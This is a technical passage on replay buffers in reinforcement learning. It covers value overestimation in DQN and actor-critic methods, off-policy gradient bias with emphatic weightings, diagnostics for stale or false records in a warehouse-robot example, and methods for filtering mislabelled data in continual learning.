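They then measured how often this happens with deep networks by running 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each. All rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted a run as "soft-diverging" if any estimate exceeded that bound.

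No run diverged without bound, but unrealistic value estimates were common. With plain Q-learning, which computes its targets with the network it is training, estimates exceeded 100 in 61 per cent of runs. With double Q-learning and a target network, they did so in about 10 per cent. The figure was 33 per cent for a variant that corrected for overestimation but had no separate network to evaluate the next action. Estimates often climbed past a million and later fell back below 100, so a check at the end of training could miss the spike.

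The other settings mattered too:

| Setting | Method | Runs with values beyond 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets over 1 step, then 10 steps | Q-learning | 94%, then 21% |
| Small network, then larger ones | Q-learning | 53%, then 67% |
| Uniform draws, then strong prioritisation | Q-learning | 52%, then 77% |
| Uniform draws, then strong prioritisation | Double Q-learning | 2%, then 23% |

The result for network size contradicted what van Hasselt and colleagues had expected, since a larger network should behave more like a table. The larger networks still played better. Runs with unrealistic values generally scored poorly, but some Q-learning runs with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

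These figures are only indirect evidence about old policies, because Van Hasselt and colleagues made the data more off-policy by drawing records with large TD errors more often, and kept the buffer at a million records throughout. The double Q-learning figures suggest that, with a target network and uniform draws, a buffer of ordinary age seldom causes this kind of instability in DQN, but they don't show how an actor-critic would fare.

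### The actor's gradient and its missing term

The buffer also determines which states the actor trains on, and this can distort the actor's updates even if the critic is perfect.

Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, introduced the objective behind most later methods. They looked for the policy π that maximises

J = Σ_s d_b(s) V_π(s)

where V_π(s) is the value of state s under the current policy and d_b(s) is the share of time that the behaviour policy spends there. In a replay buffer, d_b is the mix of states that all the stored policies visited. While the buffer still holds the robot's first week along the walls, J rewards the actor for behaving well there, even if it no longer goes there. Novati and Koumoutsakos (2019), in *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay*, warn that as the two sets of states drift apart, raising J may not improve what the current policy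 actually earns.

The way the actor climbs this objective introduces a further error. V_π(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions, so by the product rule the gradient has two terms:

∇J = Σ_s d_b(s) Σ_a [ Q(s, a) ∇π(a|s) + π(a|s) ∇Q(s, a) ]

The ∇π term is the effect of choosing differently in s while behaving as before in all later states. The ∇Q term is the effect of the same parameter change on later behaviour, which changes the value of each action in s. Degris and colleagues dropped the ∇Q term because it is hard to estimate from off-policy data.

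The paper originally offered proofs that the shortened update still improves the policy. An erratum limits these results to policies with separate parameters for each state, and credits Hamid Maei with spotting the problem. An improvement in one state can make the choice in another state worse when the states share parameters, but not when their parameters are separate.

*An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (Imani, Graves and White, 2018) describes a small problem in which the shortened update fails. Going left from the start state leads to state X, and going right leads to state Y. The episode ends after one more choice. Left is the better action in X and right is the better action in Y, but the actor cannot tell the two states apart, so it must behave the same way in both. The behaviour policy goes left a quarter of the time, so the start state makes up 50%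 of the data, X 12.5% and Y 37.5%.

If left in X gives a reward of 2, right in Y gives 1, everything else gives 0 and there is no discounting, then always going left gives J = 0.5 × 2 + 0.125 × 2 = 1.25. Always going right gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.875, so left is better. (The rewards of 2 and 1 are the largest available in a version of the problem that Imani and colleagues built for continuous actions.) But in the shortened update, X pulls the shared choice to the left with a strength of 0.125 × 2 = 0.25, and Y pulls it to the right with a strength of 0.375 × 1 = 0.375, so the actor learns to go right in both. This lowers X's value, so the actor gradually comes to prefer right in the start state as well.

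The shortened update overlooks that a good policy goes to X much more often than the old policy did. Imani and colleagues proved that the correct gradient keeps only the ∇π term but replaces d_b with a different weight for each state, the "emphatic weighting" m:

m(s′) = d_b(s′) + γ Σ_s Σ_a m(s) π(a|s) P(s′|s, a)

P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. A state's weight is therefore its own share of the data plus the weight of each state that leads to it, multiplied by the probability of that move under the current policy. If the current policy goes left 90 per cent of the time, X has a weight of 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.575 and Y has a weight of 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.425. The pulls are now 1.15 to the left and 0.425 to the right, so the actor keeps going left.

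Imani and colleagues started two actors at this nearly optimal policy and gave each one exact values to rule out critic error. The actor with the shortened update moved to the worse policy, while the other improved until it reached the best one. The shortened update also failed with a learned critic. The deterministic policy gradient, the actor update in DDPG, failed too in the continuous version.

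People still use the shortened update despite this flaw. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as biased but reasonably effective, and as the starting point for many widely used deep methods. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) also drops the ∇Q term, and justifies this by citing the result for separate parameters. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2021) gives one reason the update works. If the actor is flexible enough to do its best in every state at once, the gradient is zero in each state separately, and the weights don't affect the solution. The conflict between X and Y arises only because the actor must compromise between them. A large network that observes the full state makes fewer such compromises than a small network, or one whose sensors can't distinguish two aisles.

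Restoring the correct weights brings its own problems. The usual estimate multiplies importance ratios along a trajectory, which makes it noisy, and some of those ratios come from outdated versions of the policy. In a longer problem with 11 states, Imani and colleagues found that estimated weights did clearly worse than exact ones. With continuous actions, the estimated weights did no better than the deterministic policy gradient. Graves and colleagues later trained a separate function to predict the weights. This matched or beat the method of Degris and colleagues in every setting they tried, but those settings covered only two classic control tasks and one small image-based task. They suggest applying only a tenth of the correction by default.

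According to the erratum, the improvement claim does hold when the behaviour policy and the current policy are the same. Keeping only recent records in the buffer should therefore reduce the actor's bias without requiring an estimate of m.

### How critic and actor amplify each other's errors

The critic's targets depend on the actor, and the actor's updates depend on the critic. In the corridor, the critic overestimated the value of driving at 1 metre per second, and the actor learned to choose that speed. The inflated value then entered the targets for states that lead into the corridor. The network also raised its estimates for similar states, possibly including the corridor itself, which pushed the actor further towards high speeds. The old records could not correct the error because none of them included driving at that speed.

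Novati and Koumoutsakos say this loop produces overestimated values that only new records from the current policy can correct. When the robot tries the high speed, it hits the wall and stores a reward of −1, but the critic learns from the crash only when the learner draws that record. At DQN's settings, with a full buffer of a million records, the average wait for the first draw is about 125,000 steps. The robot will store more crashes in the meantime, so the correction starts sooner, but the many older records in a large buffer dilute it.

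If the robot then settles on driving slowly, the crash records will eventually leave the buffer and the critic may overrate the high speed again. A short age limit therefore helps correct new errors in the critic faster, but it also sooner discards the records that help keep old errors from returning.

Prioritised replay can strengthen the loop. In *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2023) argue that a record with a large TD error is useful for training the critic but poorly suited to training the actor, because the critic's estimate there is probably wrong. They show that training the actor on such records can push its gradient away from the one the true values would give. The proof assumes that a larger TD error goes with a larger value error at the record's state or the next one. They show that this relationship is possible but not guaranteed.

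Their method trains the critic on records with large TD errors and the actor on records with small ones. On simulated robots, it outperformed other corrections to prioritised replay, and it beat standard actor-critics in most of the tasks. They also found that learning became less stable when the two networks trained on entirely different data, so both needed to share some uniformly drawn records. Filtering records for only one of the networks could therefore make learning less stable if it leaves them too few records in common.

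### Value error in current methods

Fujimoto and colleagues experimented with an algorithm that had one critic and no protection against overestimation. Most actor-critics now have some protection. TD3, a successor to DDPG, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets, as does SAC. TQC trains critics that predict a range of possible returns and leaves out the highest predictions.

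*A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (2026) tested five such methods on four simulated robots. For states from the trained policies, it compared the critics' average prediction with the discounted reward the policy went on to earn. On Hopper, SAC, TD3 and TQC almost never overestimated. DDPG's estimates had diverged on the same robot, but DDPG was learning from a fixed or borrowed buffer, while these methods collected their own data. On Ant, SAC and TQC overestimated more often than GeZo-SAC, the method the paper proposes.

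Taking the lower of two value estimates can overcorrect for overestimation. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) found that it made SAC undervalue actions, and that this hurt agents with small actor networks. Using the average or even the higher estimate raised the values and often improved performance, in some cases for full-sized actors too.

Value error also varies during training. In a two-million-step SAC run on a four-legged robot, *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation* (2026) found that the error was still oscillating late in training, and attributes this to continued undirected exploration. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) instead traces overestimation in off-policy actor-critics to uncertainty in the bootstrapped targets, and derives a correction that lowers each target according to that uncertainty. None of these comparisons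 varied the age of the records alone, so they cannot show how much of the error comes from earlier policies.

They do show that the size of the value error is a poor guide to how well the robot performs. GeZo-SAC had the largest gap between predicted and actual returns on three of the four robots, yet it earned the highest return on one of those and the second highest on another. TQC earned more than GeZo-SAC on the Humanoid robot despite overestimating more often. As with the flipped rewards in CartPole, performance depends on whether the value estimates still rank the actions correctly. In the corridor, the harm came from ranking 1 metre per second above 0.4, a mistake that the average value error could easily fail to reveal.

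## Testing whether the buffer is causing the harm

When a robot starts to perform badly, the fault may lie in its replay buffer, in the network trained on that buffer, or elsewhere. Logs and ordinary test drives can help narrow the search, but finding the cause usually requires retraining with a different buffer or a fresh network. Retraining takes more work, so it makes sense to check the logs and run the test drives first.

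### Compare predictions with returns

The operator turns off exploration, lets the robot drive, and logs the critic's estimate for each action it takes. After each trip, the operator adds up the discounted rewards that followed each step to get the return. If the estimates exceed the returns on average, the critic overestimates. For example, an estimate of 0.95 is 0.14 too high if the return was 0.81. Any estimate above 1 must be wrong, even without a test drive, because a trip earns at most one delivery reward of 1.

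In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver compared DQN's value estimates with its returns and found overestimation in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose. In Pong, DQN played optimally even though its estimates were slightly too high.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) ran a similar test on DDPG with two simulated robots in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, the paper that introduced TD3. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes that started in states from the buffer. DDPG's critic clearly overestimated the returns. Starting from stored states tests the critic on states it was trained on, while an ordinary evaluation run covers only the states that the current policy reaches. But restarting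 from a stored state usually requires a simulator.

Small details can create a false gap between value estimates and measured returns, or hide a real one. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) clipped Atari rewards to between −1 and 1 during training, so it clipped them in the returns too. SAC's critic includes a bonus for varied actions, so the returns must also include it. *Deep Double Q-learning* also kept one action in a thousand random, because a fully greedy player can get stuck. In Breakout, for example, it may never press the button that launches the ball.

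When a time limit cut off a test episode, they added the critic's own value for the last state to the return. This made little difference in episodes of 27,000 steps, because discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces that value to under 0.5 per cent of its size in the return from every step except about the last 530. With a limit of 200 steps, the return from every step would include at least 13 per cent of that value, so the test would partly compare the critic with itself.

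If the bump sensor still fails to register collisions during the test drives, the critic's estimates and the measured returns both leave out the penalty, so comparing them won't reveal the false rewards. The operator needs another record of collisions, such as video or the repair log. An average can also hide errors that cancel, such as estimates that are 3 too high in one aisle and 3 too low in another. If false alarms have taught the robot to avoid a clear aisle, it won't enter that aisle during the test drives, so the operator has to send it in and then let the policy take over.

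Overestimation alone isn't evidence of bad records. Nagarajan and colleagues tested Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues designed to reduce overestimation, on 57 games. It still overestimated in 56 of them, even though nothing was wrong with the buffer. Nagarajan and colleagues' own method trains two value functions that supply each other's targets. On 11 of the games, they also gave each function its own half of the buffer. This reduced overestimation further but lowered the scores slightly, or substantially when the two functions shared no network layers. So a change to the buffer can improve the value estimates and still make the policy worse.

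### Split the prediction error by age and source

The operator can also freeze the networks, compute the TD error of every stored record, and average the errors by the record's age and source (such as a robot, sensor or software version).

In the one-state loop with a tenth of the rewards recorded as −1, the estimate settles at 8 instead of 10. A correct record then has a target of 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 and an error of +0.2, while a false one has a target of 6.2 and an error of −1.8. Over the whole buffer the errors average 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, even though the estimate is 2 too low. If all the false rewards came from one robot, splitting the errors by robot would make its records stand out. But splitting by source reveals a fault only when some of the records are free of it. If every reward in the buffer were −1, the estimate would settle at −10 and every error would be 0.

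A large error can have three causes:

- *A false record.* The errors cluster on one sensor or software version and usually have the same sign, while other robots' records of the same places fit well.
- *A changed world.* The errors separate records from before and after a certain date, for every robot that used the affected area.
- *A true event not yet learned.* The errors are largest in recent or rare records and shrink with further training.

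The third pattern is hard to tell from the first because a large network can also memorise false records, which shrinks their errors too. Single records are also unreliable evidence. If an action succeeds half the time, each record of it has a large error even when the value estimate is exactly right, so only averages over groups of records are informative.

Errors on new records may be large simply because the learner has replayed those records only a few times. Old records often describe places the robot no longer visits, which the critic may fit poorly. A fair comparison of two sources therefore uses records of similar age from the same part of the warehouse.

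Prediction error is better for choosing which records to inspect than for discarding them automatically. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, giving less weight to records with high prediction error did not help after a permanent change.

### Measure the distance from the current policy

If the records look accurate, the buffer may still contain the wrong mix of actions. The importance ratio measures this for a single record. The effective sample size summarises it for a set of n records:

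effective sample size = n / (1 + variance of the importance ratio)

Suppose that 90 of 100 records have a ratio of 0.5 and the other 10 have a ratio of 5.5. The average ratio is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1, and the variance is 0.9 × (0.5 − 1)² + 0.1 × (5.5 − 1)² = 2.25. The effective sample size is 100/(1 + 2.25), so the old records provide about as much information as 31 fresh ones. Most of the loss comes from the ten records with high ratios, which carry more than half of the total weight.

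Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a 1992 report and show that it rests on several loose approximations. The formula is meant to measure how much noisier an average over weighted old records is than an average over fresh ones. That depends on the quantity being averaged, but the formula uses only the weights. It could give 31 for both the average speed and the collision rate, even if only two of the 100 records contain a collision. The usual estimate of the effective sample size also never falls below 1, even when the true variance is infinite and the weighted average is useless. The derivation also assumes that a single policy collected all the data, whereas a replay buffer mixes data from many.

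The formula can also give a high effective sample size when the buffer lacks the robot's most common action. At the corner where the robot now turns left one time in twenty instead of half the time, left turns have a ratio of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and right turns have a ratio of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. With 50 records of each, the effective sample size is about 55. If a filter then deleted the right turns and 100 left turns remained, every ratio would be 0.1 and the effective sample size would rise to 100, even though the buffer would contain no right turns, which the robot now makes 95% of the time. The average ratio would reveal the problem, because it should be close to 1 and would be 0.1.

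Neither figure measures the mix of states, and neither applies to DDPG or TD3, whose actors output a single action instead of a probability for each possible action. With these algorithms, the operator can measure how far each stored action is from the one the actor would now choose in the same state. Novati and Koumoutsakos track a measure of distance from the policy throughout training.

A low effective sample size doesn't prove harm either, because a critic with one-step targets can learn from actions the current policy rarely takes. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) studied such effects in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*. They used eight small environments where they could compute the true values, which let them replace one part of Q-learning at a time with an exact calculation.

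In the version without sampling error, the amount the training distribution changed from one round to the next had little relation to the returns. Prioritised sampling changed the distribution most and still did well, and the best results generally came from distributions that covered many states and actions, including that of a replay buffer. With limited samples, drawing from the buffer gave a lower prediction error on the current policy's own states than training only on that policy's data, because the variety in the old records outweighed their mismatch with the current policy.

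But their results do not show that the mismatch is harmless. In a test with a replay buffer and limited data, they reweighted the records to match the current policy's mix of states and actions exactly. On a scale where the best policy scores 1, this raised the average return from 0.18 to 0.45 with a small network and from 0.23 to 0.39 with a larger one. Nobody can compute these weights exactly outside such small problems. The environments never changed and the records were accurate, so the favourable results for old data apply only to records from earlier policies.

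### Change only the buffer

A direct test starts several training runs from the same saved checkpoint and varies only the buffer. One run keeps the full buffer, another clears it, a third keeps only the newest records, and a fourth keeps an equally large random sample of the whole history. All the runs then train for the same number of steps. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses this design.

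The random sample is necessary because keeping only the newest records changes both the age and the number of records in the buffer. A smaller buffer holds less variety, which can make the critic overfit, and new data makes up a larger share of it sooner. The random sample is just as small but includes old records, so a difference in results between the two small buffers must come from which records they keep.

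| Newest records, against the full buffer | Random sample, against the full buffer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Better | No better | Old records do harm |
| Better | Equally better | A smaller buffer helps, whatever the records' age |
| About the same | Worse | Dropping old records helps about as much as having fewer records hurts |
| Worse | Equally worse | The learner needs more records, and their age matters little |

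To test for a suspected fault rather than for age, the operator deletes the suspect records in one branch. In another, the operator deletes an equal number of sound records, preferably of similar age and from the same aisles. Without the second branch, a drop in performance might only mean that the critic has lost its records of those aisles.

If updates in the cleared branch resume as soon as the buffer holds a few hundred new records, the learner will train on those few repeatedly, which can itself cause harm. All branches should therefore collect the same number of new records before any of them resumes training.

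A checkpoint must also contain more than the network's weights. In *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) survey what else carries history between updates, such as the optimizer's running averages of past gradients and the order of the data. They recommend branching at a clear boundary and resetting one of these at a time. At the usual settings of Adam, a common optimizer, a past gradient's contribution to the slower running average halves after about 700 updates. If the program drops this average when it restarts with an empty buffer, the operator may attribute a change to the buffer that the optimizer caused.

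Pairing the seeds makes small effects easier to detect. Paul and Nema (2023), in *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step*, gave run i of every condition the same initial network and started each episode in that run from the same state. Branches already share a network, so the operator pairs the start states and the random numbers used for exploration. Suppose three pairs of runs score 40, 70 and 100 with the full buffer and 45, 76 and 104 with the trimmed one. The average gain of 5 looks small compared with the spread of 60 between seeds, but the gains within each pair are 5, 6 and 4. Pairing helps less as training continues, because the branches visit different states once their policies differ.

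Three pairs are rarely enough. Paul and Nema used 30 runs per condition and reported both a confidence interval, which shows how precisely they estimated the average, and a tolerance interval, which shows where at least 90 per cent of individual runs should fall. Someone with a single robot to deploy may care more about the tolerance interval. Branches from one checkpoint share a training history, so the test should include several checkpoints from separate training runs.

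Branching is easy in a simulator. A real robot would have to run each branch in the same warehouse under similar conditions. Training the branches on stored data alone could give misleading results, because the robot would never test the actions whose values a branch overestimates.

### Ask whether the fault is in the network

If changing the buffer makes no difference, the damage may already be in the weights. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) describes a tendency to overfit early experience that impairs all later learning. In one experiment, a SAC agent collected 100 records on a simulated four-legged robot, trained on them for 100,000 updates, and then resumed normal training. It still had not recovered after almost a million new records.

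In a second experiment, a SAC agent trained with nine updates per step performed poorly. When a new agent with the same settings and randomly initialised networks was given that agent's buffer, it improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had collected good enough data but could no longer learn from it.

An operator can run the same swap on a suspect system by training two fresh learners, one starting with the old buffer and the other with an empty one. The learner given the old buffer must be allowed to act, as the fresh learner was in this experiment. If it does well, the old network was at fault. If it does clearly worse than the learner that started with an empty buffer, the old buffer is doing harm.

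As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues propose periodically reinitialising the last layers of the network, or the whole network for SAC, while keeping the buffer. The table shows SAC's scores on ten simulated control tasks, averaged over the middle half of the results. The maximum score is 1,000.

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
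| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Resets helped a lot when the learner made many updates per step. At one update per step they seemed to hurt, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Fu and colleagues also found that an intermediate number of updates per record worked best, and that too many led to overfitting.

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) question whether overfitting is the right explanation. They repeated the first experiment on a simpler task, with 1,000 records and up to 100,000 updates. An overfitted critic should at least be accurate on the records it trained on, but this critic's values diverged even there. The agents usually started learning again, but slowly, because they first had to unlearn the huge values. Hussing and colleagues suspect that the divergence begins when the critic overrates actions that the buffer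 doesn't contain, and that the optimizer's running averages then amplify it. Keeping the actor close to the stored actions greatly reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it.

Some networks also showed signs of loss of plasticity, becoming less able to learn from new data. In some runs, the value estimates crashed from very high to very low, and the network's internal features became nearly redundant. Some of these networks recovered when new data contradicted their estimates, but others did not.

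Rescaling the critic's last hidden layer to a fixed length stopped the divergence in this experiment and let the agent start learning immediately afterwards. It also improved on ordinary SAC at 8 and 32 updates per step without any resets. In ordinary training at 32 updates per step, values diverged at arbitrary times, so a run that starts well can still diverge later. Logging the critic's average value on stored records is an easy way to catch this.

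Clearing the buffer does not remove errors the network has already learned. If the robot has trained on thousands of missed collisions, deleting those records prevents further damage, but the critic will still overestimate the value of the aisle until new records correct it. Resetting the network removes the learned error, but the network will learn it again if it retrains on the same false records. The operator therefore needs to repair the buffer before resetting the network. Emptying the whole buffer would also remove the false records, but when Nikishin and colleagues cleared the buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

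When Nikishin and colleagues reset layers of their agents' networks but kept the buffer, the agents usually regained their earlier performance within a few thousand steps. Even a temporary drop in performance may be unacceptable for a working robot, and they suggest training the new layers on stored data for a while before the agent acts again.

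## Keeping wrong records out and finding those already stored

Stopping a false record before it enters the buffer takes less work than finding it later. At entry, the program can check a record against physical limits, readings from other sensors and raw logs that may be gone a month later. Later, the operator often has to guess from the learner's own errors which records are false.

### Checks at entry

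A range check rejects impossible readings, such as a position outside the warehouse or a battery level above 100 per cent. A consistency check compares fields with each other. If the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second and a step lasts a tenth of a second, the positions in s and s′ cannot be more than 10 centimetres apart, so if a record puts them three metres apart, at least one is wrong. A reward of 0 is suspicious if the wheels stopped suddenly while the motors drew full current.

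The limits should be based on what is physically possible rather than what is usual. A limit at the 99th percentile of past decelerations would block records of the hardest collisions along with the faulty ones. Blocked records should go to a separate log, because a sudden increase in them is often the first sign of a failing sensor. The gaps they leave should also be marked for learners that sum rewards over several steps, which would otherwise treat the records on either side as consecutive.

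Recording a timeout as the end of the task can badly distort value estimates, so each record needs one flag for the end of the task and another for a stop by the software. The program must also store the last state before the reset. Some simulators reset automatically and return the first state of the next episode. If the program stores that state as s′, the robot appears to jump back to its starting point.

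### Quarantine and provenance

Some labels are unreliable at first and improve with time. A report that the robot brought the wrong bin may come from the packing table an hour after the delivery. The program can hold such records outside the buffer until the report is due.

*SEED* (2026) waits 1, 3 or 11 months before adding programs to a malware detector's replay buffer, because their training labels become more accurate in the months after they first appear. Storing the early labels significantly degraded the detector, since replay repeatedly trained it on them. A long delay gives better labels but leaves the newest malware out of the buffer, which matters when malware is changing.

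If no later report will arrive, the learner can hold new items in a waiting area and check each label twice. In *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (2025), a network scores each labelled item on arrival by how strongly its prediction supports the label. When the waiting area is full, the latest version of the network scores the items again. An item moves into the clean or the noisy replay buffer only if the two results agree.

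Provenance data helps operators remove bad records when a fault is discovered late. Each record should include the identity of the robot and sensor, the software version, the labeller if there was one, and the time. If a technician finds that a bump sensor jammed on Tuesday at ten, the operator can then delete that sensor's records from ten o'clock onwards without guessing which are false. Any relabelled copies of a trip that the learner has made need the same information and the original's identifier, or they will stay in the buffer when the operator deletes the original.

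### Hindsight records that could never occur

Hindsight relabelling can turn true records into false ones. Suppose a robot has to push a box to a mark, and the reward is 0 when the box is there and −1 otherwise. If the robot drives past the box without touching it, hindsight relabelling treats the box's final position as the goal. Because the box never moved, it was at this goal all along, so every action in the trip gets the success reward, including driving away.

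Manela and Biess (2019), in *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization*, argue that records that start with the goal already reached should have no weight. To correct for the mix of records in a buffer, one would weight each record by its probability in real experience divided by its probability in the buffer. A real episode ends when the goal is reached, so a record that starts with the goal already reached has a real probability of 0 and a weight of 0, which amounts to deleting it. Manela and Biess check each relabelled record before storage and skip it if the state before the action already met the new goal.

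The filter was tested with DDPG on three simulated tasks, with 15 runs each. In two, a hand had to pick up a ball and throw it into a hole, once with a wall in the way. In the third, a jointed arm threw the ball. Without the filter, the success rate stayed near zero. The filter raised it in all three tasks, but least with the arm, which reached the ball more easily and so produced fewer episodes in which the ball never moved. Agents trained without the filter mostly had higher value estimates at the start of an episode than those trained with it, even though they performed much worse. Choosing more useful substitute goals improved the results further.

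The argument depends on the episode ending at the goal. If the robot has to hold the box in place for a while, some true records start at the goal, and the filter would remove them even though the robot needs them.

### The small-loss rule

The hindsight filter works because someone knows exactly what the fault looks like, which nobody does for a mislabelled photograph. Most methods for classifiers rely instead on the observation that neural networks fit the correct labels early in training, because those follow a common pattern, and memorise the wrong ones later.

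The measure is the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the stored label. If the network is 90 per cent sure that a photograph shows a cat and the label is "cat", the loss is 0.1. If the label is "dog" and the network gives dogs 5 per cent, the loss is 3.0. Bang, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries*, apply the rule as follows:

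1. Compute the loss of every item in the buffer.
2. Fit two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for the low group and one for the high group.
3. Calculate the probability that each item belongs to the low group.
4. Treat items with a probability of at least 0.5 as correctly labelled.

PuriDivER keeps examples with suspect labels because a small buffer has few items to spare. If the network makes a prediction for such an example with high confidence, the method blends the stored label with that prediction. Otherwise, it ignores the label and only trains the network to give the same answer for two altered versions of the image.

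Replay undermines the rule by giving the network time to memorise wrong labels. Once it has memorised the mislabelled cat, it gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and the loss is 0.1, the same as for a correct label. This happens quickly with a small buffer. Bang and colleagues trained for 256 passes over a memory of 500 images, whereas DQN replays each record about eight times. A network that learns a series of tasks also starts each one with useful features from the last, so it fits both correct and wrong labels faster.

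Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024), in *May the Forgetting Be with You*, measured the effect by running CNLL, an earlier small-loss method, on images with 40 per cent wrong labels. With an unlimited buffer, its accuracy was 57 per cent after one pass over each task and 43 per cent after fifty. PuriDivER had the same weakness. When they froze its memory after the first pass over each task, its accuracy on a 100-class problem with 20 per cent wrong labels rose from 28 to 41 per cent.

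Alternate Experience Replay deliberately makes the network forget stored items. It alternates between two kinds of pass over the data. The first trains on new and stored items together and leaves the buffer unchanged. The second trains on new items only. Without rehearsal, the loss rises much faster on mislabelled stored items than on correctly labelled ones, so the method can again use low loss as a sign of a correct label when it updates the buffer. It then restores the network to its state before the forgetting pass, so half of the passes do not improve the network.

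*Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) detects wrong labels by comparing items with each other instead of using the loss. New items first enter a delay buffer, and a network trains on the images without their labels, so wrong labels cannot affect it. An item that resembles many others with the same label is probably labeled correctly, while an outlier is suspect. Items that pass this check move to a purified buffer, on which the final classifier trains.

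Kim and colleagues compared Self-Purified Replay with AUM, a detector that tracks how training on each item progresses. With a buffer of 500 images and 20 per cent wrong labels, AUM filtered out 36 per cent of the errors and Self-Purified Replay filtered out 76 per cent. At 60 per cent wrong labels, the figures were 12 and 54 per cent. Kim and colleagues explain that detectors like AUM need far more data than a small buffer holds.

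### Tests with wrong labels

All three methods were designed for a classifier that learns tasks one after another and keeps only a small sample of past images. The researchers replaced a known share of the labels at random and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. "Plain replay" keeps a random sample of the stream with no protection against errors.

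| Method | Images and buffer | Wrong labels | Plain replay | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Purified Replay | CIFAR-10, 500 | 20 / 40 / 60% | 19.6 / 18.5 / 16.8% | 43.9 / 43.0 / 40.0% |
| PuriDivER | CIFAR-10, 500 | 20 / 40 / 60% | 54.5 / 39.2 / 28.7% | 61.3 / 59.2 / 52.4% |
| PuriDivER | CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 20 / 40 / 60% | 29.4 / 19.3 / 10.5% | 35.6 / 33.4 / 28.8% |
| Alternate Experience Replay | CIFAR-100, 50 passes per task | 20 / 40 / 60% | 25.1 / 14.6 / 8.9% | 44.3 / 38.6 / 26.3% |

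The rows cannot be compared with each other because Self-Purified Replay's tasks had no classes in common, which causes much more forgetting, while PuriDivER's tasks shared classes. Within each row, the protected learner is more accurate than plain replay at every noise rate and loses a smaller share of its accuracy as errors increase, but only PuriDivER loses fewer percentage points. Self-Purified Replay also gains a great deal from learning without labels. With that alone and an unfiltered buffer, it reached 40.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the lowest noise rate.

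Millunzi and colleagues tested their method on data with 60 per cent of the labels wrong, adding its parts one at a time. Admitting only the quarter of each new batch with the lowest loss raised accuracy from 11.7 to 20.0 per cent, the largest single gain. Alternating between replay and forgetting raised it to 24.2 per cent, and a better rule for choosing which items to replace raised it to 26.3 per cent. Much of the benefit comes from filtering records strictly before they are stored, even when the correct labels are unknown.

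Random label errors are easier to find than the ones people make. When Bang and colleagues mislabelled CIFAR-10 images as similar classes at a rate of 40 per cent, PuriDivER scored 47.1 per cent and plain replay scored 40.0. With random errors, PuriDivER scored 59.2. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs from the web with about 20 per cent wrong labels, PuriDivER scored only 13.4 per cent, against 11.6 for plain replay.

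A filter can also worsen results. On WebVision, another set of web images, Self-Purified Replay scored 40 per cent with its filter and 48 per cent without it. Kim and colleagues suspect that classes such as "Spiral" are too abstract for the method. Photographs of spirals may have little in common, so a correctly labelled one can look like an outlier.

*ErrorEraser* (2025) looks for wrong labels and tries to undo what the network has already learned from them. It estimates how densely the data cluster, treats items in sparse regions as probable errors, and then adjusts the network's decision boundaries around typical examples.

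### A clean memory or a varied one

The photographs with the lowest loss are typical ones, such as a cat facing the camera in good light. A buffer that holds only these has few wrong labels, but the network learns little from it about cats seen from behind. Unusual photographs are the most informative, but they have a high loss, like mislabelled ones.

PuriDivER handles this conflict with a score for each item:

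score = (1 − α) × loss + α × similarity to other items with the same label

When a new item arrives, the item with the highest score leaves. At α = 0 the method removes whatever looks mislabelled, and at α = 1 it removes whatever looks redundant. Bang and colleagues tried several fixed values on CIFAR-10:

| α | 20% wrong labels | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.4% | 55.1% | 51.6% |
| 0.3 | 58.1% | 55.3% | 52.6% |
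| 0.5 | 60.5% | 57.0% | 47.1% |
| 0.6 | 29.5% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| 1.0 | 26.1% | 19.4% | 19.3% |

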